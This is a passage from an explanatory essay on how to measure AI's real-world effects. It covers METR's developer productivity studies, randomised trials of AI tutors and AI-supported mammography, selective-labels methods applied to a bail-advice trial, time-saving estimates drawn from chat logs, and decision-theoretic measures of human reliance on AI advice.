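METR concludes that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the difference. AI saved about 6% of the time across the sample, with savings of 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the saving to about 20%.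 This figure is only illustrative. If AI cuts a task from 20 hours to two, it saves 90% of the time, far more than TFD assumed for the missing half.

### Self-reported gains and newer METR results

METR's later estimates come from surveys and company records. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

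There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable, yet METR was finding a slowdown in its first trial around that time. The two groups did different work, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

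METR (2026), in a separate note, gives a simpler explanation than exaggeration for the gap between speed and value. Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours, so the engineer does it 33% faster. If they still spend half the day on each activity, they now write four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so they are 50% faster on the new mix of tasks.

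The gain in value lies between those two figures, as long as the engineer divides their time sensibly. It is 41% under one formula METR uses for the value of the day's work. The range widens as AI gets better at some tasks. If pull requests had taken five hours each and now took one, the gains would be 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. People who think about their current tasks will therefore report a larger gain than their employer sees, even if they judge every task correctly.

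In its newest result, from November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR based the estimate on an 11-week review of the company's internal data. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In informal polls, staff said that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

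This estimate covers more powerful AI than either trial did, but it has no control group. METR compared Anthropic with its own past and had to judge how much of the change came from AI. Outsiders can't check that judgment because Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR found most useful out of the published report.

### How the outcome shapes the answer in trials of AI tutors

Education trials show how much a result can depend on what researchers measure. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students with ChatGPT got 48% more practice problems right than students without it, but scored 17% lower on a later test of the same topic. They didn't notice that it had harmed their learning. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%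 and left test scores unchanged.

Researchers reported three larger trials of AI tutors in 2026, with very different results.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 48 classrooms | 53 grades in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Compared with | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | The same courses without the tutor |
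| Outcome | Test based on the curriculum | The district's regular maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect of access, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |
| Use of the tutor | 69% of students for at least 12 hours | Median student on a third of practice days | About 15% of students at least once |

In Sierra Leone, an outside firm wrote and ran the tests, which matched what the classes were studying. Such tests usually pick up the effects of a short course better than general tests do. The interval around the result was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who started out stronger gained more, so the average is a poor guide for a school that wants to help those who are behind. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public database of trials, 1,637 of the 1,763 students took the final test. The trial measured Gemini combined with lessons planned by teachers, work in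 pairs and class discussion of the results, so Gemini on its own might have had a much smaller effect.

The same problem is more obvious in a Tennessee trial, where students practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those expected from the platform without AI. That expectation comes from separate, non-randomised studies, because their trial had no group using Khan Academy alone. But the tutor had little chance to make a difference, since students messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

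To isolate the AI tutor's effect, researchers have to give everyone the same software and randomise only the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) did this with more than 6,000 students in the same district and tested them a week later. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. If the trial had measured only the amount of practice, the AI would have looked worse, whatever the students learned. Oreopoulos and Low say that in a companion experiment, AI had a positive but small and imprecise effect on the test a week later.

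People can choose different figures from the same trial, even for the same outcome. Oreopoulos and Low also estimated that a full year of active participation in Tennessee raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the effect of access. Khan Academy's founder, Khan, focuses on this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is the better guide for a school that can keep students in the programme all year, but a district that can't should expect something closer to the effect of access, an estimate that includes students who left the remedial lessons after improving.

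In the Maryland trial, Jing Liu and colleagues randomly gave some instructors a study assistant for their courses, based on the older model GPT-4o. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that among 1,353 students taking the same courses, those with access got final grades 4.12 points lower out of 100 (the 0.37 standard deviations in the table). Across all 2,379 students, the difference was 2.88 points and not statistically significant.

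Only 14.63% of students with access ever used the assistant. If it had affected only its users, the formula for the effect of use would give a loss of 28 points for each of them, which is hard to believe. Access probably also affected students who never used it. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that access may have reduced visits to office hours and time with other students. The university's provost suggested that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and led students to use other AI tools. The result could also be due to chance, because a few strict graders among only 30 instructors could shift the average.

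Another university trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), found the opposite. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers measured learning mainly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59). The tools, the way students used them and the outcome all differed from those in the Maryland trial, so we can't tell from the two trials which difference mattered most.

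### A medical trial that followed patients

In medicine, an AI tool can find more disease without making patients healthier. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. A better sign that screening works is a fall in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

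The final results came out in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer, a cancer news site, reported a 12% reduction.

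Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra detections, so it adds little separate evidence of a benefit to patients. The published rates imply about 338 detected and 82 interval cancers with AI, and about 262 and 93 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

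The saving in radiologists' time is well established, but the effect on patients could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The worst case in that range is about one extra interval cancer per 3,000 women. A health service short of radiologists might accept that risk, especially since the most likely result is a small improvement. These figures cover interval cancers and not deaths, which would take longer to measure.

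### What trials miss, and proposed remedies

Most trials are too short to detect a gradual loss of skill. Researchers in Turkey detected the harm from ChatGPT after a few practice sessions because they tested students without it. METR's trials had no such test, and METR couldn't easily have added one because every developer worked both with and without AI. To measure skill loss at work, researchers would have to randomise people for months or years and then take the tool away for a while.

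Trials that measure only users' time can also miss effects on other people. METR's developers reported their own time, but not the time their colleagues spent reviewing the code. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a ten-week trial with 193 Turkish teachers, some of whom got an AI assistant for preparing lessons and exams. Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable and less interesting. Their average test scores didn't change, but scores fell among those whose teachers' classes had done worse before the trial. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial doesn't show how teaching with AI compares with teaching without it.

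An AI model may also be out of date before a trial's results appear. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and published its final results in 2026. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the trial. Google defends short trials that let the model change, arguing that real classrooms also use whatever version is current. Such a trial can help a school decide whether to adopt Gemini now, but it can't separate the effects of the two models.

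*StudentBench* (2026) deals with turnover in AI models by comparing many tutors at once. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of several AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor, without telling them which AI model they had. All the AI tutors used the same two prompts, so a new model could be added without redesigning the experiment. The researchers found that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Their comparisons of individual AI tutors are less certain, because they tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests.

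Each of METR's proposed remedies has a drawback. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay could persuade more people to work without AI, but they become more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $300 in the AI group and $3,000 in the other. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks, as Google did with its engineers, stops people from withholding tasks but makes the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing also prevents most withholding, but more people may refuse to join, and the estimates become less precise.

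METR also suggests surveying managers as well as AI users, and asking the same people again later to see whether their forecasts came true. Another idea is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them. This gives people a reason to answer honestly and shows what the tool is worth to someone who has already built their work around it.

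## Estimating payoffs when some outcomes are never seen

In the trials of tutors and programming tools, researchers could observe the outcome for almost everyone who took part. In many real decisions, some outcomes are never seen. A judge who jails someone before trial never learns whether that person would have offended if released. Court records show when a released person is arrested again, but they don't show when a judge mistakenly detained someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A court that judged itself by its records would see only the errors of leniency, so harsher decisions would always seem to improve its performance.

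Researchers call this problem selective labels. (A "label" in machine learning is the correct answer for a case.) A decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, so some errors leave no record. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out how well a candidate works only by hiring them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes only in the cases they choose to investigate. In medicine, a doctor who treats a patient can't observe whether the patient would have recovered without treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as common wherever a decision screens people in or out.

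AI outputs pose the same problem. If a company's staff rewrite every draft that an AI system marks as doubtful, the company never learns how many of those drafts its customers would have accepted. If it sends the other drafts unread, it learns only about the errors that someone reports.

### Why observed error rates mislead

Suppose judges see 100 defendants with similar criminal records. They release 80, of whom 16 offend, and detain 20 who seem more dangerous in court. The observed rate of offending is 20%. If 12 of the 20 detained people would also have offended had they been released, the true rate for all 100 is 28%.

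A model trained on the 80 known outcomes would learn the 20% rate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model predicts what happens to people a judge has already chosen to release. If the court then used the model to decide whom to release, it would lose the judges' screening, which had kept the rate down to 20%.

One remedy is to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would behave alike, whether or not a judge released them. This gives an exact figure, but a wrong one if judges respond to things the data leave out, such as how someone behaves in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives only a range of possible results when judges have such extra information. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 20 detained people might have offended,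 so the true rate is between 16% and 36%.

Calculating the exact figure also requires judges to release at least some people of every kind. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The state can't learn from its data how these people would have behaved if released, no matter how many cases it collects.

### Randomly showing or hiding the advice

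Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a way to compare judges' decisions with and without AI advice that doesn't require guessing the missing outcomes. They used it in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail. An algorithm produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half, selected at random. The judge always made the final decision, so a court can use this design even where the law doesn't allow automated decisions.

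The method requires that the advice affect what defendants do later only by changing the judge's decision. This requirement would not be met if, for example, judges told defendants about their scores and this frightened some of them into behaving better. The judge's experience with the advice in one case must also not affect later cases. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests.

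They count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended if released. The court can see the first kind but not the second. But everyone who would not offend if released either gets released or gets needless bail, so in each group

share who would not offend = share released who don't offend + share given needless bail

Nobody knows the share on the left, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. It therefore cancels when one group's equation is subtracted from the other's. If advice leads judges to release one fewer harmless person per hundred, they must be giving needless bail to one more. So

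change in error rate = change in releases that end in an offence − change in releases that don't

Both terms on the right are visible. The table shows a made-up example in which advice makes judges slightly stricter.

| Per 100 cases | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 18 | 14 | −4 |
| Released and did not offend | 57 | 56 | −1 |
| Total errors if 65 people would not offend | 26 | 23 | −3 |
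| Total errors if 80 people would not offend | 41 | 38 | −3 |

The error rate itself could be anywhere from 18% to 43% without advice, depending on how many people would not have offended. But the advice prevents three errors per hundred cases in every scenario. (One line of the published derivation has a sign the wrong way round, but the final formula is correct.)

If needless bail is w times as bad as a release that ends in an offence, the second term in the formula is multiplied by w. This is the same as counting each release as −1 if the person offends and +w if they don't, counting each bail decision as 0, and comparing the two groups' averages. A bank could do the same by randomly showing an AI credit score to its loan officers. It would count the profit on each good loan, the loss on each bad one and zero for each refusal. The difference in average profit would be the payoff of showing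 the credit score.

The definition of an error depends only on what someone would do if released without bail, so requiring bail from a person who would offend always counts as correct. This is a weakness, because some people pay the deposit, go free and offend anyway.

### What happened in Dane County

The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple risk score based on age and criminal history, plus a formula that turns the score into a recommendation. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the recommendation in 1,891 cases.

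| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge had not seen the advice | Judge had seen the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Release | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge did not see the PSA's advice, the judge's decisions differed from it in about 30% of cases. Showing the advice raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. Some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, so the share of people given cash bail stayed at about a quarter.

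Despite the extra agreement, the decisions' error rate for new offences was essentially the same with and without the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same study, also found no significant improvement for missed court dates or new violent offences.

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases where showing the advice would help. The best rule they found, showing it only for people with both a fairly high risk score and a warning about violence, would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point. They present these results as an illustration of the method, based on interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases.

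### Why a system acting alone can only be bounded

Comparing the PSA with the judge is harder because no group in the trial had its cases decided by the PSA alone. Where the two agree, they make the same errors, which cancel out. Where the PSA recommended bail and the judge released the person, the court can see who was right. It cannot see this in the 9.4% of cases where the judge set bail and the PSA would have released the person.

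In this category, the PSA would have made 9.4 more errors per hundred cases than the judge if all of those people would have offended, and 9.4 fewer if none would have. The difference between their overall error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 18.8 percentage points wide.

The other half of the trial narrows this range. Random assignment gave both groups a similar mix of people, and a judge who had seen the advice overruled a recommendation to release in only 7.4% of cases. More outcomes are visible in that group, which reduces the range's width to at most about 15 points. The range would be even narrower if the judge and the algorithm disagreed less often.

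Even with this uncertainty, the data show that the PSA alone would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a release that ends in an offence. For new offences, the judge was clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better. For violent offences, the preprint puts the threshold at 0.35, so neither is clearly better for anyone who considers a violent offence more than about three times as bad as needless bail. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

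The same method can evaluate a system that nobody used in the trial, as long as the system can produce a decision for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and prompted it to choose between release and bail. Its choices were also harsher than the judge's and would have required needless bail substantially more often. The test used one old model and one prompt, and the model was given only a list of facts about each person, so the result doesn't show how current models would do. A court that kept the trial data could test a newer model on the same cases without running another trial.

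### Roll-outs, cut-offs and assignment to decision-makers

Organisations that can't randomise AI advice can sometimes estimate its effects from the way they introduced it. In their preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues mention earlier studies that used gradual roll-outs, score cut-offs and the nearly random assignment of cases to decision-makers. Without deliberate randomisation, these methods rely on assumptions that may be wrong.

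In a staggered roll-out, some offices get a tool before others. Suppose an insurer gives an AI tool to half of its offices in January. By March, the time per claim has fallen from 50 to 40 minutes in those offices and from 50 to 46 minutes in the offices still waiting. The estimated saving is the difference between the two improvements:

effect = (50 − 40) − (50 − 46) = 6 minutes

This assumes that both sets of offices would have improved equally without the tool. If the insurer started with its best-run offices, they might have improved faster anyway, and the estimate would be too high. If staff in the waiting offices were already using AI tools of their own, the estimate would be too low. Comparing the offices' trends over the previous year can reveal the first problem but not the second. Once every office has the tool, the early offices are a poor comparison for the late ones, because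 staff in the early offices may still be getting better at using it.

A score cut-off allows a comparison between almost identical cases. Suppose a company automatically approves expense claims that an AI system scores at 90 or above and sends the rest to a person. Claims scoring 89 and 91 should be similar, so a sudden change in results at 90 shows the effect of human review. This assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. The assumption fails if employees learn to reword claims until they reach 90, because people trying to avoid review would then submit a disproportionate share of the claims just above the cut-off.

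The company also has to audit claims on both sides of the cut-off in the same way. Otherwise it will find more errors among the claims that a person reviewed only because someone looked at them. Even a sound comparison measures the effect only near the cut-off, so it can't show whether the company could safely stop reviewing claims that score 60.

When cases are assigned to decision-makers almost at random, an analyst can estimate some of the outcomes that are missing because of selective labels. Suppose a court assigns each case to whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. A strict judge releases 70 of every 100 people, and 7 of them offend. A lenient judge releases 80, and 11 offend. The ten extra releases led to four extra offences, so people whom only the lenient judge would release have a 40% chance of offending. The analyst can use this figure to estimate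 what would happen if an algorithm led the strict judge to release more people.

The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus ten more. If one judge worries mainly about drug cases and the other about theft, they will release somewhat different groups of people, and the 40% won't describe any actual group. The calculation also assumes that judges affect offending only through the decision to release. In Dane County, judges can also order monitoring or drug tests, so a lenient judge who used these more often would change how the released people behave. And people whom every judge detains stay out of the data.

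### Inferring time savings from chat logs

AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude itself supplied the missing figure. For 100,000 conversations, it estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user spent with it:

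time saving = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if the whole American economy adopted such models over ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year.

The method assumes that Claude can estimate well how long a task takes both with and without AI. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for the developers' forecasts. The developers knew the projects, while Claude saw only a title and description. This tests only the estimates of time without AI, and only for software.

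The larger problem is work done outside the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends half an hour checking the result, the saving falls to 47%, and with 72 minutes of checking it falls to zero. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't count this time and that its estimates are therefore probably too high.

In January, Anthropic (2026) added an estimate of how often Claude succeeded at each task, based on asking Claude about the transcripts. Multiplying each task's time saving by its success rate reduced the gain in annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points. For use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, the gain fell to 1.0. Anthropic also considered that tasks AI doesn't speed up could hold back the rest of a job, as when a teacher plans lessons faster but spends just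 as long in class. Under one assumption about how much this matters, the gains fell from 1.2 to 0.8 points and from 1.0 to 0.6.

The adjustment for success is still generous, because it treats a failed attempt as saving no time rather than wasting time. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 with AI, and two thirds of attempts succeed. Anthropic's method, which applies the success rate to the logarithm of the speed-up, reduces the speed-up from 5 times to about 2.9 times. But if the user does the task by hand after each failure, the average time is 18 minutes plus a third of 90, or 48 minutes, a speed-up of only about 1.9 times. Anthropic's adjustment fits better if workers know which parts of a task suit AI and use it only for those.

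Success rates from logs also suffer from selective labels. In the logs, a user who believes a wrong answer and leaves satisfied looks much like one who got a right answer. The logs also omit tasks people never brought to Claude because they expected it to fail. Anthropic points out that a better model may not raise the measured success rate, since users may give it harder work. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often, so a change in who uses Claude could also look like a change in the model. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds a user survey to learn about effects outside the conversations, though surveys have the problems of self-reported gains.

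METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies a similar method to 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. GPT-5 estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which someone typed a message. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Half an hour spent reading code without typing would add little or nothing to the time with AI, making the speed-up look larger.

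METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gains, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. GPT-5 was also estimating how long a typical engineer would take, but staff specialise and would have done their own tasks faster. The transcripts also leave out work done without AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

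GPT-5 was also instructed to count a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint, so a task with an unnoticed error would still add to the estimated saving. METR checked the time estimates against 34 human ones, and the two usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, but it didn't check the judgments of success. METR suggests comparing the method with a randomised trial, which could show how much to discount estimates from transcripts.

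## How much of the available payoff people capture

Trials and other comparisons can show how much people gain from an AI system, but not how much more they could have gained from the same outputs. Suppose a hospital finds that its doctors make slightly fewer mistakes with AI advice than without it. If the doctors already use the advice as well as possible, only a better system will reduce mistakes further. If they don't, training or a clearer display might help more than a new system.

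### The usual measure of appropriate reliance

Researchers usually study this by measuring "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. In a typical experiment, people answer a question, see the AI's answer and can then change their own. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. The first answer matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI if the two agreed from the start.

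Ten of the 22 experiments still judged reliance only by comparing the advice with the final decision. By this method, someone who accepts wrong advice has over-relied on the AI even if they would have made the same mistake without it.

Another ten used two scores that cover only initial disagreements:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where only the person was right at first

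Suppose only the AI was right in 50 cases, and the person switched to its answer in 40 of them, so their relative AI reliance is 0.8. In another 20 cases only the person was right, and they kept their answer in 10, so their relative self-reliance is 0.5. If the person became more willing to follow the AI without getting better at telling good advice from bad, the first score would rise and the second would fall.

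Combining everything into one score hides whether people can distinguish right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people make this distinction. In one breakdown, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the combined score. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

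Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual measure because, like the narrow definition of over-reliance, it scores each choice by its outcome. A doctor may have good reason to think the AI's diagnosis is 90% likely to be right and their own only 10%, but the measure will still count following the AI as over-reliance the one time in ten that the AI is wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* likewise argues that any definition has to allow for how little people know when they decide.

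The measure also gives small and large mistakes equal weight. If the AI's answer has a 51% chance of being right and the person's has 49%, picking the person's answer lowers the chance of being right by only 2 percentage points. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the same choice lowers it by 80 points.

Guo and colleagues add that the measure can lead to contradictory advice. When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better to follow it every time, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But researchers who apply the usual measure to such results often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance. A manager couldn't tell from this whether staff should follow the AI more or less.

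### Baseline, benchmark and two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues propose comparing people's actual payoff with two others. The baseline is the payoff from always using the person's own answer or always using the AI's, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the payoff of an ideal chooser who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. The ideal chooser doesn't know the correct answer, so they still make some mistakes. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

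The scale resembles the value score for weather forecasts, except that its top represents the best possible use of imperfect information instead of a perfect forecast.

People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate the best payoff that anyone could reach while following the AI in the same share of disagreements as the person did:

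reliance loss = (benchmark − best payoff at the person's level of reliance) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best payoff at the person's level of reliance − actual payoff) / (benchmark − baseline)

The table shows a made-up example with 100 disagreements over yes-or-no questions. One side must be right each time, and the AI is right in 60.

| | Followed the AI: right | Followed the AI: wrong | Kept own answer: right | Kept own answer: wrong | Total right |
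|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ideal chooser | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Ana | 41 | 19 | 21 | 19 | 62 |
| Ben | 52 | 28 | 12 | 8 | 64 |

Always keeping one's own answer would get 40 right, so the baseline is 60. The ideal chooser follows the AI in 60 cases and gets 80 right, which makes 20 points available. Ana also follows the AI in 60 cases, so her reliance loss is zero. But she gets only 62 right. She loses 18 of the 20 points, all by choosing the wrong cases, so her discrimination loss is 90%. The usual measure would find 19 cases of over-reliance and 19 of under-reliance for Ana, and ten of each for the ideal chooser, even though no one could choose better.

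Ben follows the AI in 80 cases, 20 too many. Where the ideal chooser would keep the person's answer, that answer is right 75% of the time and the AI's is right 25% of the time. If those cases all look alike, following the AI in one of them lowers the score by half a point on average, so the highest score anyone could get while following the AI 80 times is 70. Ben gets 64. His reliance loss is 50% and his discrimination loss is 30%. Ben's level of reliance is much worse than Ana's, yet he gets two more answers right. A manager who looked only at how often each of them followed the AI would mistakenly retrain Ben instead of Ana.

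The two losses may also need different remedies. Someone with a large reliance loss may misjudge the AI's overall accuracy, and telling them how accurate it is might be enough. Someone like Ana needs help recognising which cases the AI handles better than she does. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

The benchmark is hard to estimate. If every case is unique, the data contain only one outcome for each, and an analyst who treats those outcomes as predictable relies on hindsight and sets the benchmark too high. Grouping similar cases avoids this but discards details that an ideal chooser could use, so it sets the benchmark too low. An analyst can calculate both benchmarks to get a range.

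A language model's wording can also leave out or obscure some of the available information. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) therefore sets its benchmark at the best decision someone could make from the information as the model expresses it.

### Three earlier experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three experiments from 2019 and 2021, all with older AI systems. In the 2019 experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews and concluded that they decided better when they got more information from the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the five conditions in which participants saw the AI's prediction. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten them in almost every condition. The benchmark was only slightly above this baseline, so participants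 had little to gain from combining their own judgment with the AI's, and the experiment was a poor test of whether people could do so.

Even so, the two losses helped explain why people who learned the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but those who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

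Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of a dominant AI by using one about as accurate as the participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. People did better with AI advice than either they or the AI did alone. Their performance did not differ significantly across four versions of the display, some with explanations and some without. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI.

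The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal chooser would have, but this reduced their payoff very little. They captured only a small part of the available payoff, and almost all of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Making these people more sceptical of AI would therefore have addressed the smaller problem. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail.

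Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own prediction first. In the original analysis, accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This result is shaky because the effect on reliance loss is reversed in an appendix that repeats the analysis with similar cases grouped.

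The main conclusions about the other two experiments held when Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the typical result was below the baseline.

### Why a more accurate AI need not help more

An AI system can improve a person's decisions only by adding to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

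If the AI reads the same scan as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion, a second flag adds no information, and the chance that the patient is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will think the chance is 83.1% and may treat a healthy patient. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

For squared error and some related measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

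gain from AI advice = value of the AI's additional information − penalty for misusing the advice

The value of the additional information is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from the advice if they already knew everything the person knew. It can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore useless advice. If the penalty is larger than this value, the person would do better without the AI.

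To see when this happens, Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI system that each estimate something from a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let h and a be the amounts of information in the person's and the AI's clues, and k the amount that both had beforehand. The person's expected squared error is 1/(k + h) alone. If they take the AI's advice and ignore the overlap, it is

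1/T + 2λa/T², where T = k + h + a

The table sets k and h to 1 and scales the results so that the person's error without AI is 100. Lower numbers are better.

| AI's clues compared with the person's | AI alone | Person with AI, 40% overlap | Person with AI, 60% overlap | Person with AI, 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | 160 | 97 | 101 | 105 |
| The same number | 100 | 84 | 93 | 102 |
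| A quarter more | 89 | 80 | 90 | 99 |

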